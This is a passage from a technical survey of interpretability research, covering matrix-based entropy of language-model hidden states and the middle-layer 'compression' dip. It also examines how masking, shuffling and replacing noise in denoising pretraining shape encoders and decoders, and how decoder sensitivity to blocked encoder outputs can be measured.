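Effective rank is a closely related measure that uses the singular values of $Z$, which are the square roots of these eigenvalues. In the example, the singular values are 2 and 1, with shares of 2/3 and 1/3, and the effective rank is about 1.89. It is never smaller than $e^S$, because squaring the singular values makes their shares less even.

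*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) states this inequality the other way round. Its proof treats each eigenvalue's share as the square of the corresponding singular value's share, but in the example the eigenvalue's share is 0.8 and the square is 4/9. The error does not affect the paper's measurements.

Skean and colleagues apply the formula to two different sets of vectors. Prompt entropy uses the hidden states of all the tokens in one text. Dataset entropy uses one vector per text, the average of that text's hidden states. Suppose "dogs" and "bark" always have perpendicular vectors of length 1. The texts "dogs bark" and "bark dogs" each have a prompt entropy of ln 2, but their averages are identical, so the dataset entropy is zero. With "dogs dogs" and "bark bark", each prompt entropy is zero and the dataset entropy is ln 2.

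A text of $N$ tokens can have a prompt entropy of at most ln $N$, so longer texts tend to have higher values. To compare texts of different lengths, researchers often divide the entropy by this maximum, which gives a normalised entropy between 0 and 1.

### Three quantities called entropy

Matrix-based entropy has the same formula as the entropies in earlier sections, but its shares are not the probabilities of any event.

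| Quantity | What the formula uses | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Output entropy | The model's probabilities for the next token | How spread out one prediction is |
| Conditional entropy of a property | The true probabilities of the labels, given a hidden state | How uncertain the label remains |
| Matrix-based entropy | The eigenvalue shares of a set of hidden states | How evenly the set spreads over directions |

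Suppose a model receives one of eight equally likely texts, and their averaged states lie at positions 1 to 8 along a single line. The dataset entropy is zero because the states all lie along one direction. But each state identifies its text, so the conditional entropy of the text given its state is zero, and the states hold all 3 bits of information about the text.

Skean and colleagues prove that the mutual information between texts and states cannot exceed the Shannon entropy of the states, which they then interpret as dataset entropy. In the example, however, the mutual information is 3 bits and the dataset entropy is zero, so the bound does not hold for dataset entropy.

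Matrix-based entropy and output entropy can also move in opposite directions. *Variable-Width Transformers* (Wu, Sieberling et al., 2026) compared standard decoders with decoders whose middle layers are narrower. The narrowed model's hidden states had higher matrix-based entropy from the middle of the network onward. The paper also used the logit lens, which applies the final readout to intermediate layers, to see what each model would predict there. The narrowed model's predictions had lower output entropy than the standard model's through much of the early and middle network.

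*Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs* (2026) is based on the expectation that the hidden states of a coherent response concentrate in a few directions, while those of an uncertain response scatter. This may be true of different responses from one model, but the comparison by Wu and colleagues suggests that it is not true between models.

### The dip in the middle layers

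Skean and colleagues measured how prompt entropy changes with depth and tested how useful each layer is. Their models included the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, the encoder BERT, and Mamba, a state-space model that carries a running summary from token to token instead of using attention. To test usefulness, they used each layer's output to represent whole texts in 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), such as classifying texts, grouping them by topic and rating how similar two sentences are.

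On nearly every task, some intermediate layer outperformed the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. Picking the best of many layers after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain, but probably not by enough to explain the larger differences.

On Wikipedia text, the prompt entropy of Pythia-410M fell sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. The dip was greater in larger versions of Pythia, and it deepened during training while the earliest layers changed little. BERT's entropy stayed high across its layers, and Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's.

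Skean and colleagues then compared entropy and six other measures with the task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M. All seven were strongly associated with the scores. Their main statistic, distance correlation, runs from 0 to 1, so it does not show whether a relationship is positive or negative. Rank correlations were mostly negative, meaning that layers with lower entropy tended to do better. This fits poorly with their theory, which links higher entropy to more robust representations.

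A correlation between a layer's entropy and its scores is weak evidence that low entropy makes the layer useful. Neighbouring layers have similar hidden states, so a single network provides few independent observations. Any quantity that rises or falls halfway through the network will also correlate with scores that peak there.

### Is next-token prediction the cause?

Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each element of a sequence from the earlier ones. They point to the contrast between Pythia and BERT, and also to image models. Four image Transformers trained in other ways, such as from labels or by filling in masked patches, became steadily more accurate towards the last layer. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image, had a dip in entropy and a peak in accuracy in its middle layers, so the dip is not limited to text.

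But Mamba is also trained to predict the next token, and its curve is fairly flat, so autoregressive training is not enough to produce a dip like Pythia's. *Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (2025) also suggests that architecture matters. Across 21 models and seven datasets, state-space models reached a higher peak effective rank, on average, than Transformers.

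Pythia and BERT differ in their training data and sizes as well as their objectives, and BERT can attend in both directions. BERT also normalises every hidden state after each addition, which keeps the states at similar lengths. Pythia normalises only the copy passed to attention and the feed-forward network, so the lengths of the hidden states themselves can become very different.

Skean and colleagues found mixed results when they measured prompt entropy in two versions of Llama 3 8B that other researchers had converted to attend in both directions and trained further. One version had higher prompt entropy than the original model. The other, which had also received supervised training, had lower prompt entropy.

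The models of Wu and colleagues are a better test, because they share an objective, a dataset and almost the same number of parameters. In the standard model with 2 billion parameters, normalised entropy fell to nearly zero in the middle layers. It did not in the narrowed model, which also predicted text slightly better, with a loss of 2.726 compared with 2.751. Training on next-token prediction therefore does not always drive entropy to nearly zero, and a model can predict text well without such low entropy.

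Wu and colleagues' entropy calculation includes coordinates that the narrow layers do not use, which bypass those layers unchanged. Some of the extra spread may therefore come from earlier layers rather than from what the narrow layers compute.

To isolate the effect of the training objective, researchers would have to vary it while keeping the architecture and attention pattern fixed. Weller and colleagues' matched encoders and decoders come closer to this than Pythia and BERT do, but they differ in attention pattern as well as objective.

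### One enormous token

In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trace the dip to a single token, the special marker that many decoders receive at the start of every text. In the early layers, a few entries of this marker's hidden state become extremely large, which researchers call massive activations. The state's length grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the other tokens' states reach a similar length only near the end of the network.

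One very long vector is enough to lower the entropy of the whole set. Let $M$ be the squared length of the marker's state $x_0$, and $R$ the total squared length of all the other states.

1. The largest eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ is the most squared length that the states have along any single direction. Along the direction of $x_0$, they have $M + \alpha R$, so $\lambda_1 \ge M + \alpha R$. Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of $R$ that lies along $x_0$. It is 0 if all the other states are perpendicular to $x_0$ and 1 if they are all parallel to it.
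2. The total squared length is $M + R$. With $c = M/R$, the largest share is therefore at least $p = (c+\alpha)/(c+1)$, which approaches 1 as $c$ grows.
3. For a given largest share, the entropy is highest when the remainder is spread evenly over the other $r-1$ directions, where $r$ is the rank of the matrix. So, as long as $p$ is at least $1/r$,

$$S \le -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p) + (1-p)\ln(r-1)$$

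Four perpendicular vectors of length 1 have four equal shares, so their entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39 nats. Multiplying one of them by 100 gives $M = 10{,}000$, $R = 3$ and $\alpha = 0$. The largest share becomes 10,000/10,003 ≈ 0.9997, and the entropy falls to about 0.003 nats. The bound is exact here because the other three shares are equal.

In Pythia-410M, the bound was loose in the early layers but almost matched the measured entropy in the middle ones. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also ran six decoders on 7,500 school math problems and compared how the marker's length and the entropy changed from layer to layer. The average correlation between the two changes was about −0.9, so entropy fell where the marker grew.

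An experiment in LLaMA3 8B tested whether the marker causes the dip by removing the first layer's feed-forward output for the marker alone. The marker's length then stayed within about twice that of the other tokens, and the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In Pythia-410M and Qwen2 7B, the marker's length builds up in several stages. Removing one stage weakened the dip, and removing all of them eliminated it.

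The paper gives these entropies in bits, but its plots for other experiments show normalised entropy. How much spread the intervention restored depends on which measure applies here. An entropy of 0.5 bits corresponds to only about 1.4 equally used directions, while a normalised entropy of 0.5 is half the maximum. Either way, the intervention is strong evidence that the marker causes most of the dip in this model, though it does not show whether the model benefits from the dip.

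The same intervention removed the model's attention sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues count a head as having a sink if it gives the marker at least 30% of its attention on average. In the affected layers, 85% to 100% of heads met this threshold before the intervention, and none did afterward. The marker's value vector is close to zero, so a head that attends to it adds almost nothing to the other tokens, much like the heads in BERT that attend to separators. The marker's length is less closely related to sinks than to entropy. Its correlation with sinks was 0.58, and in some models the sinks remained even when the dip in entropy disappeared.

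A single token with a very long vector may also explain another finding by Skean and colleagues. They measured entropy at several points within each layer and found that it drops mainly after the layer adds its result to the running hidden state. The normalised copy passed to attention showed only mild compression. Normalisation gives all token vectors similar lengths, so it would remove most of the effect of one very long vector.

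A single token may not account for the whole dip in entropy in every model. *The Router Within* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) left out the token with the longest hidden state in Qwen3-32B, and the entropy still fell from 4.01 to 1.83 within one layer. A second token with a very long hidden state could have caused this, since models can have several, or the remaining states may have moved closer to a common direction.

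### What "compression" can mean

Two sets of hidden states can both have low entropy and still differ in an important way. The table compares the two sets from the example above with a third, in which four vectors all have 1 in the first coordinate and 0.02 in one other coordinate, which is different for each vector.

| Set of four vectors | Eigenvalues | Entropy (nats) | Smallest distance between two vectors |
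|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular, all of length 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 | 1.41 |
| Perpendicular, one of length 100 | 10,000, 1, 1, 1 | 0.003 | 1.41 |
| Nearly parallel | 4.0004, 0.0004, 0.0004, 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.03 |

In the second set, no vector has become harder to recover. The three short vectors have not moved, and the long one has moved further from them. A linear map that divides one coordinate by 100 restores the original set. The nearly parallel vectors are also distinct, but an error of 0.02 in each could make two of them coincide, while errors of up to 0.7 would not make any two vectors in the second set coincide.

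Rounding can still lose information in the second set if the number format uses one scale for all values. For example, 15 evenly spaced levels from −100 to 100 are about 14 apart, so all three short vectors round to zero.

In a decoder, the first position can attend only to itself, so if every text begins with the same marker, the marker's hidden state is the same for every text. This hidden state contains no information about the text, but if the vector is long enough, it can push the prompt entropy almost to zero.

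Compression could mean three different things:

- The layer has lost information about the input. Low matrix-based entropy is not evidence of this, and the injectivity theorem rules it out for an idealised decoder.
- A given class of probes extracts less from the layer. Only a probe can test this.
- The squared length of the hidden states is concentrated in a few directions. This is what matrix-based entropy measures.

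"Concentration" would be a less misleading name for what the dip in entropy shows. Researchers can find out how much of the dip comes from hidden states with very large norms by scaling all hidden states to the same norm and recalculating the entropy.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested extractability directly in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*. They trained linear probes to identify the token at each position from the whole vocabulary, which is harder than picking it from the words in one sentence, the task Brunner and colleagues had used. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, the probes did very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle, then partly recovered before declining again near the end.

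The token is therefore harder to extract linearly in roughly the layers where entropy is low. But Rizwan and colleagues also found a similar dip in extractability in an embedding model adapted from Gemma 3 to attend in both directions, whose entropy stays roughly constant with depth. So the dip can occur without a drop in entropy, and the entropy curve is a poor substitute for the probe.

The result also depends on which hidden states go into the set. In *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected the states at one fixed position across 262,144 texts and estimated their entropy by converting each state into binary features. In Llama 3.2 1B, this entropy rose with depth instead of dipping. The numbers are not comparable with those from the eigenvalue formula because the method is different. But the set differs too.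 It shows how much the states vary between texts rather than within one, and at any position after the first, it leaves out the enormous marker.

### Choosing layers by entropy

If entropy predicted which layers are most useful, researchers could choose a layer without testing them all. Two methods from 2026 use entropy to choose a layer, but they lead to opposite choices.

Chen and colleagues look for the layer with the lowest entropy. Their system helps an AI agent choose which of many instruction documents to load for a task. It uses two trained linear maps to compare the hidden states for the task with those for each document. In Qwen3-32B, the entropy was lowest after layer 45 of 64, and when they trained the maps at every depth, this layer worked best. But when they compared the raw hidden states by cosine, it was the second worst. Linear maps could therefore extract useful information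 from this layer that was hard to detect from the angles between the hidden states.

In *Surfing the Activation Wave*, Goel, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) look for high entropy instead. They work on speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them. The small model receives hidden states from a few layers of the large one, and choosing these layers better should lead the large model to accept more of the drafted tokens. Goel and colleagues first discard positions where the large model's output entropy is low, then search for the layers whose combined hidden states have the highest matrix-based entropy.

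In Qwen3-4B, three layers chosen this way increased the number of accepted tokens by 1.6% to 2.2% compared with the usual choice of one early, one middle and one late layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, three layers chosen the same way did 1.0% worse than the usual choice. Goel and colleagues suggest that Llama's layers resemble one another more, so the choice matters less.

In Qwen3-4B, a set with very low entropy did worse than the other sets of three layers, though slightly better than the last layer alone. But this set consisted of the first two layers and the last, so its poor result may be due to the layers' positions rather than the set's entropy.

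The two methods calculate entropy differently and serve different purposes. Drafting requires predicting the next token, while matching a task to a document depends more on overall meaning. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found a similar split. When they applied the readout to intermediate layers, next-token predictions improved steadily with depth, with perplexity falling from more than 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the end. But linear probes trained to answer science questions did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the model.

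Even for embedding tasks, the evidence conflicts on whether the lowest-entropy layers give the best scores. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues repeated the 32-task study with larger decoders and again found the best scores at 25% to 75% of depth, where entropy is low. Rizwan and colleagues, who also used tasks from MTEB, found that scores for classification and retrieval dipped at 40% to 60% of depth, near where entropy is lowest, and usually peaked in the last few layers. The studies used different models, so both patterns may be real. Someone choosing a layer for a new model would still have to test several on the intended task.

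## How do models trained to undo different kinds of noise differ inside?

A comparison between Pythia and BERT cannot isolate the effect of the training objective. Baziotis and colleagues came much closer in 2021 by pretraining encoder-decoders with the same architecture on the same text and varying how they corrupted the input. They used three probes to test, in every model, what the encoder's outputs contain, how certain the decoder is, and how much the decoder depends on the encoder's outputs for corrupted words.

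### One architecture, three kinds of noise

Baziotis and colleagues pretrained separate models for English-German, English-Nepali and English-Sinhala, using untranslated text in both languages. Each model has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with hidden states of 512 numbers, like the original Transformer. Pretraining took 300,000 steps of 24,000 tokens, or about 7 billion tokens per model. The probe results below are for English-German, and the results for the other two pairs were very similar.

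The main models learned to undo masking, replacing or shuffling. Masking and replacing each affected 35% of the words. A second network, the generator, proposed the replacements by predicting masked tokens.

The training signal reaches the encoder only through the decoder, which reconstructs the original sentence, so some models added an auxiliary loss on the encoder. In one masking model, the encoder had to predict the masked words from its own outputs. In one replacement model, the encoder shared its weights with the generator, so it also learned to predict masked tokens. In another, the encoder had to label each word as genuine or replaced.

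### Three probes on the same models

The first probe is a linear classifier that predicts the original word at a position from the encoder's output there. It resembles the token-identifiability test by Brunner and colleagues, but at a corrupted position the correct answer is the word that the noise removed. If the noise replaced "dogs" with "cats" to produce "The cats near the gate sleep", the classifier should predict "dogs" from the encoder's output for "cats". Baziotis and colleagues trained it for 50,000 steps with the rest of the model frozen.

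The second probe measures the entropy of the decoder's output distribution for each word it reconstructs. The third blocks the encoder's outputs at the corrupted positions and measures the change in the decoder's loss. An output can be blocked by zeroing, which replaces it with a vector of zeros, or by mixing, which replaces it with an output from another sentence.

At uncorrupted positions, the first probe had a perplexity close to 1 in every model, so the encoders preserved those words almost perfectly. The other results differ widely:

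| Measurement | Masking | Shuffling | Replacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the first probe, corrupted positions | 256.5 | 1,274.9 | 1,816.4 |
| Decoder entropy, original words | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.63 |
| Decoder entropy, corrupted words | 2.99 | 0.16 | 2.85 |
| Decoder loss, nothing blocked | 1.46 | 0.68 | 1.55 |
| Decoder loss after zeroing | 2.69 | 8.40 | 1.49 |
| Decoder loss after mixing | 3.35 | 10.36 | 1.50 |

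The losses are in nats, and the entropies presumably are too. An entropy of 2.99 nats corresponds to a choice among about 20 equally likely words, and a loss of 8.40 nats corresponds to a perplexity of about 4,400.

### Masking: copying and predicting

The masking model's decoder copies the visible words with complete certainty but is very uncertain about the missing ones. It can treat the two differently because the mask symbol marks exactly which words are missing, and the visible words are always correct.

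The encoder only partly fills in the missing words. A perplexity of 256.5 means that the linear probe is left with about 8 bits of uncertainty per missing word. With the auxiliary loss, the perplexity fell to 91.8, or about 6.5 bits. Some improvement is unsurprising, because that loss trains the encoder on almost the same task as the probe. Still, the drop shows that an encoder of this size can make the missing words much easier to extract, though training on reconstruction alone did not lead it to do so.

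The two masking models reconstructed sentences equally well before any blocking, but zeroing the outputs at masked positions hurt reconstruction more in the model with the auxiliary loss. Baziotis and colleagues explain that this model's encoder does more of the reconstruction, so its decoder relies more on those outputs. This is an inference, but it is well supported, since both models learned from the same noise and lost the same kind of outputs, and the effect was larger in the model whose outputs contained more extractable information.

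Mixing does more harm than zeroing because it adds misleading information. The decoder has learned to copy any word that looks visible, so an output from another sentence may lead it to copy a word that does not belong in the current sentence.

Baziotis and colleagues also plotted the encoder's outputs with t-SNE, which arranges vectors in two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close together. Masked and visible words formed separate regions, which they say enables the decoder to copy with certainty. But with the auxiliary loss, the two became indistinguishable in the plot, and the decoder still copied visible words with certainty. Either the decoder doesn't need a clear separation, or the separation still exists in directions that the plot doesn't show.

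### Shuffling: the right words in the wrong order

A shuffled sentence still contains all its words. Given "dogs The near gate the bark", a decoder that has just produced "The" only has to choose among the other five words, and grammar rules out several of them. This explains why the decoder's entropy is so low, even for words that have moved.

However, the decoder is probably too confident. If its probabilities matched the true ones, its average loss would equal its average entropy. Its loss was 0.68, while its entropy was at most 0.16, so it must sometimes give very little probability to the correct word, an error that cannot be detected from entropy alone.

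Baziotis and colleagues concluded from the first probe's high perplexity that the encoder leaves the words in the order it receives them and the decoder reorders them. They showed only that the word that belongs at a position is hard to extract from the encoder's output there. They did not test for the word that the noise had put there, but the encoder probably preserves it too, given the near-perfect results at undisturbed positions. The original word is still available in the encoder's output at another position.

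The encoder does distinguish some displaced words from the rest. In the t-SNE plots, more of the displaced words formed their own clusters in later layers. Most of the clustered words were punctuation marks, which are easy to recognise as out of place.

Blocking the displaced words raised the perplexity from about 2 to about 4,400 with zeroing and 32,000 with mixing. Baziotis and colleagues point out that even a weak language model, with no access to the source sentence, should do much better than 4,400. The decoder therefore did not fall back on predicting from the earlier words.

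This shows a strong dependence on the encoder, but the size of the effect cannot be compared directly with the masking results. The masking model was pretrained on sentences with missing words, while the shuffling model had always received every word. Shuffling may also displace more than 35% of the words, in which case the experiment blocked a larger part of the sentence.

Baziotis and colleagues also suggest that shuffling mainly trains the decoder as a language model. The blocking results support only the narrower claim that the decoder has learned to recognise which of the available words should come next, but cannot readily produce a word the encoder has not supplied.

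### Replacing: any word could be false

A model trained on replacements cannot simply copy its input, because any word could be a substitute. This explains why its decoder had an entropy of 0.63 on genuine words, where the masking model had none. On replaced words, the entropy was 2.85. The decoder can evidently often recognise the substitutes, since they are in random positions and its entropy would otherwise be about the same for both groups.

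Baziotis and colleagues suspect that the encoder treats the replacements as genuine words and passes them on to the decoder. The first probe is only indirect evidence for this, because it shows that a linear classifier has great difficulty recovering "dogs" from the encoder's output for "cats", but not that the output still identifies "cats". In the t-SNE plots, genuine and false words mostly overlapped, but the last layer had a cluster of only false words, so the encoder may pass on some information about which words are suspect.

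The perplexity of 1,816.4 also overstates how much less the encoder recovers than it does with masking. A mask symbol shows that a word is missing, but a replaced word has no such marker, so the classifier must also detect the replacement. A classifier that could not detect replacements at all would do best to give about 65% of the probability to the word it finds and divide the other 35% among the alternatives. This would multiply the perplexity on replaced words by 1/0.35, or about 2.9. The measured perplexity was 7.1 times as high as for masking, so for a well-calibrated classifier, the difficulty of detecting replacements explains only part of the difference.

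Blocking the outputs for replaced words slightly improved reconstruction, lowering the loss from 1.55 to 1.49 or 1.50. Baziotis and colleagues conclude that the models learn to ignore these words. This is plausible, but the average loss would also stay about the same if useful and misleading information cancelled out. For example, "sleep" in place of "bark" is the wrong verb but correctly indicates a plural. Comparing the decoder's individual predictions before and after blocking would show whether it ignores these outputs. The mixing result shows that the decoder can discount words that don't fit the sentence, since random outputs did hardly any more harm than zeros.

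The auxiliary losses illustrate the difference between what can be extracted from the encoder and what the decoder uses. Sharing weights with the generator and learning to detect false words both made the original words easier to extract from the encoder's outputs, but neither clearly changed the decoder's entropy. Learning to detect false words also made the reconstruction worse.

### Copying in larger models

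Larger summarization models also have low output entropy when they copy. *Understanding Neural Abstractive Summarization Models via Uncertainty* (Xu, Desai and Durrett, 2020) studied the large version of BART and a similar model, PEGASUS, after fine-tuning on news articles. The study sorted the models' word choices by whether each new word and the one before it appeared together in the article, and calculated entropy over the most probable words that together made up 95% of the probability.

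On a dataset whose summaries borrow heavily from the articles, the median entropy was 0.95 nats for word pairs that appeared in the article and 2.27 for those that did not. On a dataset with more paraphrasing, the medians were 1.20 and 1.75. Matching pairs are only a rough sign of copying, because a common pair such as "of the" can appear in both the article and the summary by chance.

The entropy of copied words was higher than in the masking model, where it was close to zero, because a summariser also has to choose what to copy. On the first dataset, entropy was highest at the start of a sentence and fell quickly once the model began copying a passage. When entropy was low, the cross-attention concentrated on a few words in the article, including the word the decoder had just written and the one it was about to write. The decoder may use the previous word to find its place in the article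 and then copy the next one, but these correlations don't establish that attention works this way.

Models that learn to copy in pretraining can also keep copying when they are fine-tuned to translate. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Copying Behaviors of Pre-Training for Neural Machine Translation*, fine-tuned mBART, a multilingual version of BART, to translate from English to German. mBART's masking objective requires it to copy about 65% of the tokens, while a translator should copy less than 10%. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, 89% of the words in its translations were copied from the English.

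Fine-tuning removed most of this habit, but not all of it:

| Translations | Words copied from the source | Share of copies that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 8.5% | – |
| Model without pretraining | 9.3% | 17.4% |
| Fine-tuned mBART | 10.8% | 27.6% |

Most of the extra copies were proper nouns. In one sentence, the pretrained model left "Marshal" in English while translating the words around it. The two models also differ in size and vocabulary, so pretraining may not account for the whole difference. But the drop from 89% to 10.8% is direct evidence that the model started with a strong tendency to copy. When Liu and colleagues reduced the probability of words that appear in the source, the share of wrong copies fell to 16.8%.

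### Translation with parallel text

Baziotis and colleagues also trained their models to translate. They used BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. Some models learned from parallel text, meaning sentences with their translations. Others also received back-translated text, in which the source side is a machine translation of genuine text in the target language. A third group had no parallel text at all and learned only from their own back-translations. The following scores are for German to English on a 2018 test set:

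| Pretraining | Parallel text | Parallel and back-translated text | No parallel text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 37.4 | – |
| Masking | 33.2 | 38.8 | 29.3 |
| Replacing | 33.5 | 38.6 | 27.4 |
| Shuffling | 31.7 | 36.9 | 20.5 |

With parallel text, masking and replacing scored almost the same. Shuffling was less than 2 points behind, and still 4.1 points better than no pretraining. From Nepali and Sinhala into English, where scores were about 10, the three kinds of noise were within 0.3 points of each other.

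The scores are similar partly because all three objectives train the decoder to produce fluent text one word at a time, given the correct earlier words. The models then learn from the parallel text how the two languages correspond, which can make up for a weak encoder.

To find out which parts of the pretrained model mattered most, Baziotis and colleagues replaced one part at a time with random weights, froze the rest, and trained only the new part to translate. Lower scores mean that the parallel text was less able to make up for the lost pretraining. These are the results from German to English on a 2019 test set:

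| Pretraining | Complete model | New encoder | New decoder | New embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 25.4 | 23.2 | 20.7 | 11.8 |
| Replacing | 25.4 | 23.1 | 22.1 | 12.0 |
| Shuffling | 23.9 | 23.0 | 20.5 | 14.4 |

In every case, replacing the pretrained decoder lowered the translation score more than replacing the encoder. Replacing the embeddings lowered it most, but the encoder, decoder and readout all share them. A new encoder lowered the shuffling model's score by only 0.9 points, and the other two models' scores by more than 2. This fits the first probe's finding that the shuffling model's encoder does little to undo the noise. The drops reflect more than the value of pretraining, because the complete model could adjust all its weights to translation, while the others could adjust only one part.

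The pretrained encoder sometimes matters more than the decoder. In *Understanding and Improving Sequence-to-Sequence Pretraining for Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2022) started from mBART's embeddings, then added either its pretrained encoder or both its encoder and decoder. With 610,000 English–German sentence pairs, the score for translation into German rose from 26.7 to 31.7 with the encoder and to 35.3 with both. The encoder alone provided 5.0 of the 8.6 points gained. Across their small datasets, its share of the gain ranged from 58% to 79%.

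The two studies do not directly contradict each other. Wang and colleagues never tested the pretrained decoder without the pretrained encoder, and the benefits of the two may overlap. They also let the whole model adapt, whereas Baziotis and colleagues froze everything except the new part. Still, Wang and colleagues' results make it unsafe to conclude that, in general, pretraining mainly benefits the decoder.

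BLEU may also hide some differences, because it gives a lower score to a good translation that is worded differently from the reference. With a large amount of parallel text, Wang and colleagues found that adding the pretrained decoder raised BLEU by 0.4 points when measured against one human translation and by 1.3 against ten. Scores roughly doubled with ten references, so only part of the larger gain reflects differences that a single reference missed.

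Baziotis and colleagues ran their three probes before the models learned to translate, so their results don't show what happened inside the models afterwards. Training on parallel text may have removed the differences between the encoders, or the models may have reached similar translation scores while still working differently.

### Translation without parallel text

The choice of noise matters much more when models train without parallel text. Shuffling scored 8.8 points below masking from German to English and 8.5 points below from English to German on the 2018 test set. These models translate a sentence, then learn to recover the original from their own translation. If they start with no information about which words correspond across the two languages, their first translations are useless and they have little to learn from.

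Baziotis and colleagues tested this ability separately with sentence retrieval. They averaged the encoder's hidden states for each sentence, subtracted the average for its language, and checked whether the closest English sentence to a German one was its translation. The shuffling model did worst, and even its embeddings matched much less well across languages than those of the other models. This supports the explanation that its encoder, not its decoder, limits its performance.

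But retrieval accuracy does not fully predict translation quality. The masking model with the auxiliary loss and the replacement model that shared weights with its generator were best at retrieval. Plain masking gave the best translations, scoring 29.3 points compared with 28.9 and 27.8 for those two. In the plain masking model, retrieval accuracy dropped in the middle layers and recovered in the last layer, which Baziotis and colleagues could not explain.

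They had expected replacing to do better than masking here, because machine translations contain plausible but wrong words, much like the input the replacement model learned from. They suggest that masking does better because it encourages copying. Names and dates are often the same in both languages, so copying them would give the first translations some correct words.

Their training procedure casts some doubt on this. To prevent the models from copying whole sentences, they allowed only tokens with a frequency of at least 1 in 1,000 during the first 2,000 steps. A language can have at most 1,000 such tokens, and few of them are likely to be names. Copying could have helped later, but probably not at the beginning. A direct test would be to prevent the masking model from copying names throughout training and see whether its advantage disappears.

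Shuffling can still be useful in combination with other noise. With parallel text, adding mild shuffling to the best replacement model improved translation between English and both Nepali and Sinhala by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Both languages usually put the verb at the end, so translating to or from English requires reordering many words. For translation without parallel text, *Denoising-based UNMT is more robust to word-order divergence than MASS-based UNMT* (2023) found that a mixture of shuffling, masking and deletion handled differences in word order better than MASS, which hides a continuous stretch of about half the sentence and trains the decoder to fill it in.

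### Larger models

No published study seems to have repeated all three probes on larger encoder-decoders. The closest follow-up in translation is *When Does Monolingual Data Help Multilingual Translation* (2023). Baziotis, Zhang and colleagues trained models with 90 million to 1.6 billion parameters on parallel and untranslated text together. They compared translation scores and did not probe hidden states.

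Their results show that model size can change how useful denoising is. On a varied test set, adding MASS made the smallest model worse than training on parallel text alone, but it helped the largest model about as much as back-translation did. At 370 million parameters, MASS also did slightly better than a BART-style objective. They suggest this is because BART's decoder receives all the earlier words, so it may rely less on the encoder, and because BART's loss includes the visible words, which rewards copying. They did not test either explanation.

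More recent work studies diffusion language models, which learn to restore text with anywhere from a few to nearly all of its tokens corrupted. They generate text by removing noise in several steps. Masking is again the most common noise. The main alternative replaces tokens with random ones from the vocabulary, which are usually less plausible than a generator's substitutes.

*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compared masking with random replacement in models with 1 billion parameters and found that masking did much better on every measure. It attributes the difficulty of random replacement mostly to turning an arbitrary wrong embedding into the right one, and less to recognising which tokens are wrong. *Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) instead stresses the need to tell wrong tokens from correct ones, which masking avoids. It also notes that a model trained with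 masking receives only correct tokens and mask symbols, so it gets no practice in correcting plausible mistakes, including its own.

The advantage of masking may not last as models grow. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that small models trained on random replacements predict text less well than those trained on masking, but that the gap narrows with size. In *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on random replacements had worse perplexity than its masked counterpart but did better on school math problems. The small translation models of 2021 may therefore be a poor guide to how the two kinds of noise compare in larger ones.

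A small experiment in *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) comes closest to repeating the first probe on a newer model. It trained classifiers on hidden states at masked positions in LLaDA, a diffusion language model, to detect whether a translation contained a major error. A linear probe reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.659 at a 10% masking rate and 0.523 at 90%, where 0.5 is chance. A more flexible probe reached 0.737 and 0.568, but the hidden states were still much less informative when most of the text was masked. The experiment varied the amount of masking but not the kind of noise, and its classifiers did not have to identify the masked words.

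## How can we measure how far a decoder relies on its encoder?

Decoder sensitivity is the rise in a decoder's loss when an experimenter blocks some or all of the encoder's outputs, as Baziotis and colleagues did for corrupted words. Let $Y$ be the next token, $P$ the prefix (the tokens before it), $R$ the encoder's outputs, $\tilde R$ the outputs after blocking, and $q$ the decoder's probabilities. Then

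$$\text{sensitivity} = \mathbb{E}[-\ln q(Y \mid P, \tilde R)] - \mathbb{E}[-\ln q(Y \mid P, R)]$$

### When the rise in loss measures information

Suppose the replacement contains no information about the input. Each loss then splits into the uncertainty that remains and an average KL divergence, just as a probe's loss does:

$$\text{normal loss} = H(Y \mid P, R) + D_{\text{normal}}, \qquad \text{blocked loss} = H(Y \mid P) + D_{\text{blocked}}$$

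Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{sensitivity} = I(Y; R \mid P) + D_{\text{blocked}} - D_{\text{normal}}$$

The first term is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the encoder's outputs reduce uncertainty about the next token once the prefix is known. Sensitivity equals this quantity if both divergences are zero, which happens when the decoder's normal probabilities are exactly right and, without the encoder, it makes the best possible prediction from the prefix.

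Decoders are not ordinarily trained to work without their encoders, so $D_{\text{blocked}}$ can be large. A plain language model, which predicts from the prefix alone, has a loss of at least $H(Y \mid P)$, so if the blocked loss is higher than the language model's, the excess must come from $D_{\text{blocked}}$. For example, if the normal loss is 1.5 nats, the blocked loss is 6 and a language model's loss is 4, the sensitivity is 4.5 nats, of which at least 2 reflect disruption rather than lost information. The shuffling model's very high perplexity after zeroing is an extreme case of this disruption.

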